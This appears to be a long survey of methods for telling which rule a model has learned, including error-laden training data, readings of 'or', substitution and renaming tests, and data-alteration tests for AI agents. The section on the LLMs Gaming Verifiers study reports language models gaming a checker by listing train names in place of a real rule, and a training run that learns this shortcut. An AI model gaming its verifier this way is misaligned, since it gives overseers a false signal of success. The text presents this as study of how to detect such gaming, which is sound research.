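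Half the solutions in the training data support the correct rule and half contradict it, so a model that reproduces those frequencies gives correct solutions a 50% probability. When errors are random, however, it may split the other 50% among many wrong answers. With 12 wrong answers, each would get about 4%, so the correct answer would be far more likely than any single wrong one, even though the model has no overall preference for correct answers.

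Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer that the error generator could produce for a problem and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the wrong answers).

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many wrong answers there are. The table compares this share with one that counts only the wrong answer that appears in the training data. The figures are averages over four seeds.

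| Model size (parameters) | Random errors, counting one wrong answer | Random errors, counting all wrong answers | Coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

For the largest of these models, the preference for correct solutions is 27.6 points above chance when only one wrong answer is counted, but 9.0 points when all of them are. Counting only one therefore overstates the preference about threefold. For the smaller models, one measure shows a preference and the other does not.

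The smaller models also give some probability to answers that never occurred in training. The full count includes those answers, so the smaller models' low shares don't show that they give errors more probability than correct answers. In a related test with no errors in the training data, the smallest model gave only 64.1% of the counted probability to correct answers, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

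A coherent false rule gives one wrong answer per problem, so both ways of counting produce the same result. The models showed no preference for the correct rule. The correct solutions' shares were slightly under 50%, partly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. On problems where the lengths matched, the largest model's share was 49.3%. The models did prefer the correct rule to a false rule built differently, with a share of 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

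The choice of measure had already misled Krestnikov. The first version of the study claimed that models reject errors they can't predict, based on an experiment that increased the number of false rules from one to two. With that change, the share of problems on which the model favoured the correct solution over one sampled wrong solution rose from 47% to 79%. When Krestnikov later counted all the wrong answers, the correct solutions' share was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two. The revised paper withdraws the claim.

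In a further experiment, the two measures gave opposite results. The training data contained one of about 17 possible wrong answers to each problem, selected by a digit in the problem. In a model with 474 million parameters, correct answers got 65.1% of the probability when Krestnikov counted only the selected wrong answer, but 43.4% when he counted all the possible wrong answers. The second figure could mean that the model had moved towards the false system, or just that it was less sure of the correct answer. Krestnikov couldn't tell which, because he had saved only ratios of probabilities.

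## When a word has several accepted readings: the case of "or"

In the earlier experiments' formulas, each operator has one fixed meaning, so a program can compute every label. The English word "or" has several accepted meanings. "The meal comes with soup or salad" usually rules out getting both, but "bring a passport or a driving licence" allows both. A model that treats "or" as exclusive where the researchers meant it as inclusive may just be using another accepted reading.

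### Questions about coloured blocks

In *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language*, Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky (2024) studied how a network learns "and" and "or" by answering questions about pictures, without being given a definition of any word. They used CLEVR, a standard collection of computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in different colours, sizes and materials. The training set has 70,000 scenes and 699,989 questions. A program writes the questions from templates and computes the answers, always treating "or" as inclusive.

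The network is called MAC (memory, attention and composition). This version works in four steps. At each step it gives weight to some words of the question and then, depending on those words, to some regions of the picture. After the fourth step it outputs a one-word answer. The researchers trained it with five random seeds for 25 epochs (passes through the training data). Its average accuracy on new questions from the same templates was 97.7%.

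After every epoch, they also asked questions in a form that the templates never produce, such as "Are there cubes that are purple or rubber?", and matching questions with "and". Each word had 15,600 question-picture pairs. The items that distinguish inclusive from exclusive "or" are those where every object of the named kind has both properties. If all the spheres in a scene are small and metal, the answer to "Are there spheres that are small or metal?" is "yes" for inclusive "or" and "no" for exclusive "or".

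Early in training, the models mostly gave the inclusive answer to these items. They gave the exclusive answer more often as training continued, and three of the five runs came to give it more than half the time. The standard deviation across the runs was large, at 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. If three runs had ended at one rate and two at another, this deviation would put the two rates roughly 70 percentage points apart, so the average may not describe any of the runs.

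### What the training questions left open

The models moved away from the inclusive reading of "or", which all their training answers assumed. However, all 63,214 training questions with "or" ask for a number, as in "How many things are blue cubes or small cylinders?" The researchers tested yes/no questions, and for these the training data never ruled out the exclusive reading. A rule that reads "or" as inclusive when counting and as exclusive in yes/no questions is therefore consistent with the training data.

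The counting questions may not have ruled out exclusive "or" very firmly either. Nothing is both a cube and a cylinder, so the two readings give the same count in the example above. The counts differ only if some object fits both descriptions, which the templates appear to allow. In a scene with a blue rubber cube, a red metal cube and a blue metal cube, the number of "blue things or metal things" is three with inclusive "or" and two with exclusive "or". The paper doesn't report how many training questions have answers that depend on the reading. Researchers could count them, because CLEVR comes with a description of the objects in each training scene.

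### The explanation from alternatives

Portelance and colleagues base their explanation on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners consider what a speaker could have said instead. A speaker who knew that both parts were true would normally have said "and", so "or" suggests that only one is. The researchers propose that the models do something similar. The "and" and "or" questions have opposite answers in many scenes. A model that learns this contrast may extend it to scenes where both properties hold, and answer "no" to the "or" question because the answer to the "and" question is "yes".

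To test this, they removed every question containing "and" from the training data and trained five new models. These gave the inclusive answer to about 70% of the distinguishing items, and four of the five runs favoured it. The result supports the idea that "and" plays a part. But the removed questions made up more than a tenth of the training questions, and about half of them were yes/no questions. The paper reports no control that removes the same number of questions that don't contain "and".

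The same kind of explanation failed for another pair of words. The models often gave the wrong answer to questions with "more" or "fewer" when the two groups of objects were the same size. Portelance and colleagues suspected competition from the phrase "the same number", but removing the questions about equal numbers didn't solve the problem. They then found that the training data rarely used "more" or "fewer" with groups of equal size, and did so only in more complicated questions. The training data has no yes/no questions with "or" at all.

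Word frequency doesn't explain the shift in any simple way. In the original data, "and" made up 56% of the uses of the two words and "or" made up 44%. In a third experiment, Portelance and colleagues changed the shares to 90% and 10%, to match the speech that young children hear. If a more common "and" competed more strongly with "or", the exclusive answers should have increased, but all five runs favoured the inclusive reading. The researchers suggest that the more even split had made the models less certain, or that the remaining "or" questions happened to be more like the test questions. Another possibility is that the shift would have come later, since these models saw only 8,610 questions with "or".

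The models may instead have confused "or" with "and", or become more likely to answer "no" to unfamiliar questions. The table shows what each rule predicts for the "or" questions.

| Rule | Objects have neither property | Objects have exactly one | Objects have both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive "or" | no | yes | yes |
| Exclusive "or" | no | yes | no |
| "Or" read as "and" | no | no | yes |
| Always "no" | no | no | no |

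A growing tendency to answer "no" can produce the exclusive answers, but confusion with "and" can't, because it predicts "yes" when both properties hold. The tendency to answer "no" would also explain two other changes in the first experiment. While the exclusive answers became more common, the models got worse at "or" questions where exactly one property held and at "and" questions where both did. The correct answer to all of these questions is "yes", and reading "or" as exclusive predicts neither decline. Portelance and colleagues attribute the declines to uncertainty between "and" and "or".

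The later experiments fit the same pattern. When the researchers removed "and" or made "or" rare, the models gave exclusive answers less often and also made fewer errors on scenes with exactly one property. The models can't have answered "no" to everything, since they scored above chance on the other items, but the averages don't show whether the runs with the most exclusive answers also made the most of these errors. Separate results for each run would help, because a run that reads "or" as exclusive should nearly always answer "yes" when exactly one property holds, while a run that drifts towards "no" should often get those items wrong.

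### Learning "and" and "or" from text alone

Unlike the block models, which had pictures to connect the words to, a model that learns only from text may find "and" and "or" hard to tell apart, because they often fit in the same places. In an early study, *AND does not mean OR*, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) trained small LSTMs and Transformers, with at most 545,000 parameters, to predict the next symbol in logical formulas. Each operator had five interchangeable symbols. If a model had learned what the symbols mean, the numbers representing the five "and" symbols should have been more similar to each other than to those representing the "or" symbols.

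The researchers compared four training sets of 100,000 formulas:

- any grammatical formula;
- only formulas that can be true;
- the shortest formula that is true in two chosen situations and false in two others;
- formulas that can be true, each followed by values that make it true.

Nearly all the models separated "not" from the other operators, probably because "not" takes one argument and the others take two. But only the smaller Transformer, trained on the formulas with truth values, separated "and" from "or" completely.

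In the first training set, little or nothing distinguishes "and" from "or". Swapping the two throughout a formula gives another grammatical formula, so if the generator picks both equally often, a model can't learn which is which. The second set contains a clue, because it leaves out "a and not a" but can include "a or not a". The clue is probably weak, since even the models trained on the first set wrote contradictions in at most 2.3% of their samples. The fourth set has a much clearer clue, because "a or b" can come with "a true, b false" but "a and b" can't.

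Traylor and colleagues examined only the numbers that a model stores for each symbol on its own, and acknowledge that the model might represent the difference elsewhere, for example when it combines a symbol with its context. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) later reported that context matters for at least one unusual use of "or" in pretrained language models. When an option occurs twice in a list, the models link each occurrence to the words around it. The paper leaves open whether this amounts to what linguists mean by the meaning of "or".

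### Relabelling English sentences

English sentences are harder to relabel than formulas because the effect of "or" depends on the rest of the sentence. Saha, Nie and Bansal (2020) collected 1,623 sentence pairs in *CONJNLI* to test whether a model can tell what follows from a sentence with "and", "or", "but" or "nor". They took the first sentence of each pair from Wikipedia and usually made the second by removing, adding or replacing one of the connected parts. Two experts then decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

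The table gives shortened versions of four of their examples. In each case, the question is whether the sentence must still be true after one option is removed.

| Sentence | Role of "or" | Shortened sentence | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He led the army to England in 870 or 871 | exclusive options | He led the army to England in 871 | not certain |
| It will rise 64 stories or 711 ft | two descriptions of the same height | It will rise 711 ft | yes |
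| He can play as a striker or a midfielder | plain disjunction | He can play as a striker | yes |
| The devices did not produce gravity or anti-gravity | disjunction under "not" | The devices did not produce gravity | yes |

The third answer may be surprising, because in logic "a or b" doesn't imply a. The answer follows here because of the word "can". "He played as a striker or a midfielder" doesn't imply that he played as a striker.

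A program that relabels such sentences would need to recognise how each one uses "or", and Saha and colleagues found no word that reliably signals the difference. They still wrote rules to label 15,000 training pairs automatically. For "or", they usually assumed that a sentence with one option removed still follows from the original. One of the experts checked 100 of the pairs, a third of them with "or", and found 70% correct. Some of the others had bad grammar rather than a wrong label. If 30% of the labels in a relabelled test set were wrong, even a model that followed the alternative rule perfectly would match only 70% of the labels.

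Removing an option also fails to separate inclusive from exclusive "or", because "870 or 871" leaves it uncertain under both readings whether the year was 871. A question that separates them needs more information. For example, if we know that someone speaks French or German, and also that they speak French, it follows that they don't speak German only if "or" is exclusive. People may disagree about which reading is natural in such a case. Saha and colleagues kept only the pairs on which both experts agreed, which gives cleaner labels but may leave out the most ambiguous uses. For scenes where both properties held, Portelance and colleagues instead reported how often a model gave each answer, without calling either correct.

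The substitution is easier to score when the replacement is less ambiguous. Saha and colleagues changed "and" to "either … or" in 100 examples. If a man received a bachelor's degree in 1967 and a PhD in 1973, it follows that he received a bachelor's degree in 1967, but this doesn't follow if he received either one or the other. RoBERTa got most of the "and" examples right, but the substitution didn't change any of its 100 answers, so it got most of the new versions wrong. The researchers conclude that it relied on word overlap, like the models that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested. The answers also fit a model that treats "either … or" as "and", and the test doesn't show which explanation is right.

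### Children who read "or" as "and"

Some young children also treat "or" like "and", and linguists disagree about why. *Conjunction as a default meaning of disjunction* (Bleotu, 2025) reports a study of Romanian three-year-olds. A puppet guessed, for example, that a hen would push either the train or the boat. The children then saw what happened and judged whether the guess was right. Of the 33 children whose answers the researchers analysed, 16 accepted the guess if the hen had pushed both objects but rejected it if she had pushed only one, as if the puppet had said "and". The table compares them with participants from an earlier study.

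| Reading of "either … or" | Age 3 | Age 5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like "and" | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Inclusive | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Exclusive | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Accepted partly true sentences | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The fourth row comes from a control that tests of models could also use. Nine of the three-year-olds accepted "either … or" in both situations, which is consistent with the inclusive reading, but they also accepted sentences with "and" when only one part was true, so their answers don't show that they understood "or".

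One theory explains the "and" reading as an inference. A child may compare "the train or the boat" with "only the train" and "only the boat", and reason that the puppet would have said one of those if it were true. Ruling out these two alternatives leaves only the case where the hen pushed both the train and the boat. If the theory is right, children should start with the inclusive reading and add the inference later. Bleotu argues against the theory because the "and" reading was more common at age three than at age five.

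Another proposal is that children ignore the connective. If they hear only "the hen pushed", "the train" and "the boat", they may assume that the hen pushed both. An experiment with an invented word, "mo", makes this plausible. When the puppet said that the hen pushed "the train mo the boat", 12 of 17 children and 13 of 20 adults treated "mo" like "and". When "mo" came before each object, 16 of the children and 16 of the adults did. People can therefore give the answers that "and" predicts without knowing what the connective means. The participants may also have assumed that an unknown connective means "and" because "and" is so common. Bleotu leaves open whether the children ignore "or" or give it the meaning of "and", since both predict the same answers in these scenes.

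## Substitution tests on language models and agents

Outsiders can't check which rules fit a large language model's pretraining data. Researchers who test such models therefore often start from a shortcut they suspect, and look for an edit that should disrupt it without changing the correct answer. With f for the intended rule, g for the alternative rule and s for the substitution, they want

f(s(x)) = f(x), but g(s(x)) ≠ g(x).

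For example, if a teacher renumbers the questions, a student who has memorised that the answer to question 3 is "Paris" will fail, but a student who knows the subject won't. In these tests, an answer that changes or stops working is the sign of the alternative rule, whereas in the tests for "not" the sign was an unchanged output.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used this design for problems in which a language model has to find a rule. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, labels every train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a minimal logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains. In the paper's simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The model could instead write "train0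 goes east", which labels both trains correctly without giving a reason.

An ordinary checking program runs the model's rule on the trains in the problem and accepts it if all the labels are right. It can't require one particular wording, because people can write the same rule in many ways, so it also accepts a list of the trains' names and labels. Helff and colleagues added another check, which gives every train and car a new name, keeps the colours and other attributes, and runs the same rule again. They call the combination Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, because the renamed problem has the same structure as the original.

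| Model's answer | Check with the original names | Check with new names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | pass | pass |
| train0 goes east | pass | fail |
| A train goes east if it has a blue car | fail | fail |

The model answers only once and never sees the new names, so unfamiliar symbols can't affect its answer. A rule that doesn't mention any train or car by name must get the same result in both checks. An answer that passes with the original names and fails with the new ones must therefore depend on the names, so researchers don't need to subtract a chance level.

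Some of these answers were harder to spot than a plain list. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule, but its condition was that the train contains one of several cars identified by name. The renaming check catches this too. It wouldn't catch a model that lists the trains by their attributes, as in "a train goes east if it has a red car and a short car, or two long blue cars, or …", because renaming doesn't change the attributes.

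Helff and colleagues tested 16 models or settings on 1,000 problems each. They were interested in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a program checks the model's answers and training reinforces the ones that pass. OpenAI's models are closed, so the researchers presumed which of them had this training. The table counts answers that passed only with the original names. The last two columns cover the hardest 250 problems, where "solved" means the answer passed both checks.

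| Model | Trained with verifiable rewards | Name-dependent answers, of 1,000 | Hardest problems: solved | Hardest problems: name-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 4 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumably | 83 | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumably | 32 | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumably | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | presumably | 368 | 3% | 74% |
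| Olmo 3.1 32B | yes | 13 | 2% | 3% |
| Olmo 3 32B | yes | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | yes | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | no | 0 each | 2% to 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 chat, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo | presumably not | 0 each | 0% to 14% | 0% |

The ordinary check alone would have been badly misleading. On the hardest problems, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% and GPT-5 about 50%, although GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3% of the problems.

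Together, the models with this training gave name-dependent answers to 500 of 8,000 problems (6%), and the models without it gave none in 8,000. But GPT-5 nano alone accounts for 368 of the 500, and three of the eight models or settings with the training gave no such answers. The two groups also differ in other ways, such as how much text the models generate before answering. GPT-5 mini gave more name-dependent answers when it had more room to reason, but Olmo 3 32B generated more text than any of the GPT-5 models and gave none.

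A training experiment is better evidence that the checker can cause the behaviour. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps on the train problems, rewarding one with the ordinary check and the other with the check that uses new names. For the first copy, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the second copy, the gap stayed close to zero. Only the checker differed between the runs, but there was only one run of each kind.

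### Renaming the words in a question

Renaming can also be done in the text that the model reads. Software testers use metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output is unknown or hard to work out. They run the program on two related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models that judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, answering "true", "false" or "unknown".

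The researchers defined 20 kinds of edit that should not change a problem's answer. Two of them rename a term throughout the problem. One renames a constant, which stands for a particular thing, such as TikTok. The other renames a predicate, which stands for a property or relation, such as "is a social media application". The researchers made each edit in a logical version of the problem, and a language model then turned the edited formulas into English. They tested six models on 3,091 pairs of original and edited problems.

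The share of answers that changed ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner. The table shows how often answers changed across all six models for the two renaming edits and, for comparison, for two edits that do not change the names.

| Edit | Changed answers |
|---|---|
| Rename a constant | 32.1% |
| Rename a predicate | 34.0% |
| Change the order of the premises | 14.8% |
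| Repeat a premise | 15.9% |

Zhou and colleagues didn't run the same problems twice, so the results don't show how many answers would have changed without any edit. They turned off random sampling where they could, but the reasoning models didn't allow this. About 15% of answers changed after reordering and repetition, which suggests that up to half of the changes after renaming may have little to do with the names.

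The edits also changed more than names. In the paper's example for predicates, an ordinary sentence about types of machine learning became "For all x, if x has property Pre1, then either x has property Pre4", followed by further options. The model answered "true" to the original and "unknown" to the edited version. The researchers count this as a failure, but "unknown" is the correct answer to the edited version. The original states that a text summarisation model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", while the edited version states only that if anything trains the model, it has property Pre1. The conclusion is that such a thing exists, which none of the edited premises guarantees.

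To estimate how often a reported change was a false alarm, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check whether the edited text matched its formula for 360 of the changed answers. GPT-5.4 flagged 54, and human reviewers found four translation errors among them. Together with one output that the scoring program had misread, these gave a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. The true rate may be higher, because the check would probably miss the problem in the printed example. The edited text there seems to match its formula, and the difference probably arose when someone first translated the original English into logic.

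Even if every edit preserved the meaning, a changed answer would show that at least one of the two answers was wrong, but not which rule the model followed. A model might change its answer from "true" to "unknown" because it relies on familiar words, loses track of symbols like "Pre1", or has trouble with longer sentences. GPT-5.2 went from a right answer to a wrong one in 16.5% of the pairs, and from a wrong answer to a different one in another 10.3%. In a further 16.4%, it gave the same wrong answer twice, which counts as consistent. A model with a faulty rule that doesn't depend on names could therefore pass every renaming test.

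To identify a rule, researchers need a substitute name for which that rule predicts a particular answer. Suppose they suspect that a model ignores the premises and judges whether the conclusion is true in real life. They can replace "salmon" with "camels", which gives the premises "all fish live in water" and "camels are fish", and the conclusion "camels live in water". The conclusion follows from the premises, so the intended answer is "true", but the suspected rule predicts "false". Replacing "salmon" with "Pre1" is a poor test because the rule predicts nothing about Pre1.

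### A decision model that responds to changed facts

Edits that change the correct answer can also fail to show which rule a model learned, even if the model responds to nearly all of them correctly. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, studied Certo, a model that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text. It reads a situation and the rules that apply, then picks the action with the highest score. In one example, the policy is to release a payment, with an exception for requests made after a deadline, which the model should deny. Changing "within the deadline" to "past the deadline" in the situation changes the correct action from releasing to denying.

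The researchers were working on a faster version of Certo that processes the situation and the actions separately, so it can store and reuse its results for each action. This version had become much worse at applying rules. They trained it on pairs of situations that differ in one condition, then tested it on 150 new pairs, counting a pair as correct only if the model got both situations right. A model that ignores the changed condition picks the same action for both, so it never gets a pair right. The model got 30% of the pairs right before this training and 98.7% (148 of 150) afterwards. A copy trained further on unrelated data got 29%. With a second seed, the model trained on the pairs got every test pair right.

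Rajput and colleagues nevertheless write that they "stop short of calling it rule-following". Because only the facts change within each pair, a model could have learned a habit such as "deny late requests" and get both sides right without using the rule. The first two rows of this table correspond to the pairs in the study, and the last two show what happens if the rule changes.

| Stated rule | Request | Correct action | Action of a model that always denies late requests and releases the rest |
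|---|---|---|---|
| Release, but deny late requests | on time | release | release |
| Release, but deny late requests | late | deny | deny |
| Deny, but release late requests | on time | deny | release |
| Deny, but release late requests | late | release | deny |

The missing control changes only the stated rule, so that a different action is correct, and keeps the facts and the list of actions the same. Comparing the second row with the fourth would do this. The researchers also propose deleting the rule or shuffling the rules between items. If the model still picked the action that the original rule requires, it couldn't have been using the rule. They call this test decisive but hadn't run it when they published the study in September 2026.

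Some of their other results make it less likely that the model relied on a simple habit. Two types of rule in the test were missing from its training. The trained model chose correctly in all the items where a rule combines several conditions, and in 73% of those where one rule takes precedence over another. However, a program had written all these items from templates, so the model may have learned a procedure that works only for such sentences.

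The training also didn't clearly help with rules that people had written. On 36 short questions about insurance, company policies and contracts, the model got 18 right both before and after the training. The slower version of Certo, which reads the rules and each action together, got 31 right. The model's unchanged score could mean that it learned a procedure specific to the templates, but real documents are also harder in other ways.

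Tests of other models have separated facts from rules more explicitly. *HOLogicBench* (2026) changes one fact in each of 250 legal and financial cases while keeping the rules fixed, and pairs each change with an edit that should not change the answer. The paper describes this as a measure of sensitivity to facts, not direct evidence of how the model reasons. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests language models that grade answers, changing the answer in one experiment and the grading criterion in another. When the researchers reversed the answer and kept the criterion fixed, the verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Changing the criterion is closer to the control Rajput and colleagues proposed, because the criterion is the rule the grader should apply.

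### Altering the data behind an answer

An AI agent that analyses data can reach the right answer without using the data. Zhang and Li (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with agents that receive a biology question and data files, write and run code, and choose from a list of answers. One question asks which gene identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the benchmark's answer is PECAM1. An agent could find this in the data, remember it, or rule out the other options because they are well-known markers of other cells.

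Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the data for each question:

- in the intact version, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the donors, which leaves the evidence unchanged;
- in the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the answer, here by deleting PECAM1;
- in the reversed version, they made the data support another option, here by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell.

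The table shows what three ways of answering predict for this question, and how many of the 16 test runs fitted each pattern.

| | Follows the data | Answers from memory | Rules out the other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence intact | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Evidence withdrawn | another answer, or a statement that the data can't decide | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Evidence reversed | PAX7 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
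| Runs that fit | 3 | 11 | 2 |

These predictions are useful only if each edit did what the researchers intended. Zhang and Li therefore chose a statistic for every question in advance. For the endothelial question, it is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and the data support the option with the highest value. They recalculated the statistic on every altered file and accepted a version only if the result matched their plan. With the same check, they found that four of the 22 questions in the original benchmark that a statistic could decide had an official answer that the original data didn't support, in one case because the gene in question was missing from the files. They removed these four and kept 18.

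Edits can also leave traces outside the data. During development, one agent discovered a swap from the header of a gzip file, a common compressed format, because the header can keep a file's old name even after someone renames the file. The biology files also contained summaries calculated before the edits, which would still have shown the original evidence. An agent that recovers the original evidence from such traces may give the original answer, and the researchers would mistake this for answering from memory.

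To prevent this, Zhang and Li passed every file through the same program, which removes the summaries and writes a standard header. They processed the original files the same way, because otherwise the agents might have recognised the altered files by their format. They also ran each agent in a separate folder with a random name. An automated check of all 2,944 runs found no attempt to read files outside the folder or to look up the benchmark's answers.

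The main results come from three Claude models that answered each question three times. Their answers matched in 98% of cases between two runs on the original data, and also in 98% between the original and intact versions. Random variation and harmless edits therefore explain very few of the changes in the other versions.

The Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data, but also 83% of the time with no data. When the evidence pointed to another option, they switched to it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. After the researchers removed the evidence, the agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In 35% of these runs, they said the question couldn't be answered from the data, but in most of those they chose the benchmark's answer anyway. The agents answered correctly on the original data, reacted when the evidence was removed and followed the reversed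 evidence in only 41% of runs.

Keeping the original answer can be reasonable, because a scientist might distrust data that contradict established biology. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found that a gene known from the eye's rod cells was most active in cone cells, concluded that the data column was mislabelled, and answered "rods". But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed the data in only 67% of reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types.

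A renaming test gave more direct evidence that agents' memory was interfering with their use of the data. For ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in the data and the question with a meaningless code. The correct analysis still leads to the same answer, but an agent can no longer use its memory of which gene marks which cell.

| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
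|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Credit after the evidence was withdrawn | 79% | 52% |

The agents could analyse the data, since they followed nearly all the reversals once codes kept them from recognising the genes. The codes also removed any other clues in the names, so Zhang and Li don't claim that memory is the only explanation.

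Hiding the gene names helped less after the researchers had withdrawn the evidence, because the agents could still eliminate options. They checked the three genes still in the data, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one. They did this partly because the questions forced them to pick an answer. In a separate experiment with all 18 questions and the real gene names, Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The agents chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and never with the original data. The credit they earned after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%.

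## What agreement shows about the computation inside a model

When a model's answers match rule g on a set of test items, it is tempting to conclude that the model learned g. That conclusion needs three premises:

- no other plausible rule gives the same answers on those items;
- the match extends to items that nobody tested;
- the edit that produced the items did not itself cause the answers.

Controls for unfamiliar input address the last premise. The first premise fails when an output fits two alternative rules, as some answers to "not (e or c)" do.

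"The model learned g" can also mean either that g predicts the model's answers or, more strongly, that the model reaches its answers by steps that correspond to g. A calculator could multiply 6 by 7 by adding up six 7s or by looking up the answer in a stored table, and the answer 42 wouldn't show which. The three premises support only the weaker claim. Gray, for example, concludes from the substitution test on operators that the model learned "the correct causal graph". The test shows which input numbers each answer depends on, but not how the model gets from those numbers to the answer, because a formula and a large lookup table could respond to the substitutions in the same way.

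### The premises in English question formation

Researchers have studied the gap between a model's answers and its computation most closely for English questions. To turn a statement into a question, the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary. Both rules move "does" in "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", because it is the first auxiliary and also belongs to the main clause. In "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule moves "does" and the linear rule moves "doesn't".

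Ahuja and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch on 50,000 questions that fit both rules and 50,000 statements that the model only had to copy. They then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules give different first words, and checked the first word of each question the models produced. Some of the copied statements had a clause after the subject, as in "the walrus who doesn't sing". When they left out the copying task, accuracy on the test sentences fell considerably, probably because the models had never seen a sentence with a clause in that position. A low score without the copying task would therefore have been weak evidence of which rule the models had learned.

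Accuracy also depended on what the models were trained to predict. Those trained to predict every word, in the statement as well as the question, chose the hierarchical rule's auxiliary in about 75% of cases on average over five seeds, and some runs reached 100%. None of the four other training methods averaged more than 60%, even when the researchers varied the network's size.

*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applies the test to networks with an added memory, and describes the 10,000 separating sentences for each task as consistent only with the hierarchical rule. That is true if the linear rule is the only competitor, but other rules are possible. One such rule moves the second auxiliary if "who" or "that" comes before the first auxiliary, and otherwise moves the first. It uses only word order, yet it gives the right question for both walrus sentences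 and for others built like them. To separate it from the hierarchical rule, researchers would need a sentence with two clauses before the main auxiliary, such as "My walrus who doesn't chase the dogs that do wait does move", where the hierarchical rule moves "does" and the word-order rule moves "do".

Ahuja and colleagues found a third rule of this kind, agreement with the first noun, in a related task where the model puts a sentence into the present tense. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject and gives "smiles". The linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun and gives "smile". The first-noun rule also gets every main verb right, because the subject of the main verb is always the first noun in this data set.

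One type of Transformer, trained to produce only the present-tense sentence, scored about as well on this task as the models trained to predict every word. The researchers suspected that it made the verb agree with the first noun. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read each word's grammatical category from the networks' internal numbers. The probes were right 99% of the time for the model trained to predict every word and 50% of the time for the model trained only on the present-tense sentence. In a simpler agreement task, the researchers scored all the verbs in each sentence instead of only the main one. A model that always used the first noun would score 33%. The models trained to predict every word did much better, so they weren't following that rule.

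The second premise, that the match extends beyond the tested items, can fail even between two kinds of separating sentence. Qin and colleagues tested tense models on sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", and on sentences with a relative clause, such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". When only 5% of the training sentences had a relative clause after the subject, most runs scored below chance on the sentences with prepositional phrases, so their answers matched the linear rule more often than not. Most scored around chance on the sentences with relative clauses. A researcher who had tested only the prepositional phrases would have overestimated how widely these models followed the linear rule.

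### Parts of one network that follow different rules

Ahuja and colleagues also examined the 48 attention heads in each of their question-forming models. These heads determine how much the processing of one word draws on earlier words. The researchers gave every head a switch and searched for a combination of settings that produced a chosen behaviour, with a penalty for each head left on. This kind of pruning leaves the learned weights unchanged, and the heads that remain on make up a subnetwork.

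They ran the search with three goals. The table shows the results for a model after 15,000 training steps, when it had mastered the ordinary sentences but mostly failed on the separating ones.

| Heads left on | Correct by the hierarchical rule on separating sentences |
|---|---|
| All 48 | 30% |
| Those that best fit the training data | 23% |
| Those that best fit 100 separating sentences | 100% |
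| Those that fit the training data but get the 100 separating sentences wrong | 0% |

The last subnetwork still answered all the ordinary sentences correctly, so its answers matched the linear rule's. The one above it followed the hierarchical rule, although the whole network usually didn't. The contrast was even larger earlier in training. At around 9,000 steps, the researchers could already find a subnetwork that scored 100% on the separating sentences, while the whole network scored 5%. Testing only the whole network would have shown little sign of the hierarchical rule.

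Both subnetworks could still be found during most of the 300,000 training steps, even as the whole network's answers moved towards the hierarchical rule. A network's answers can therefore match one rule while the network contains parts that would follow another.

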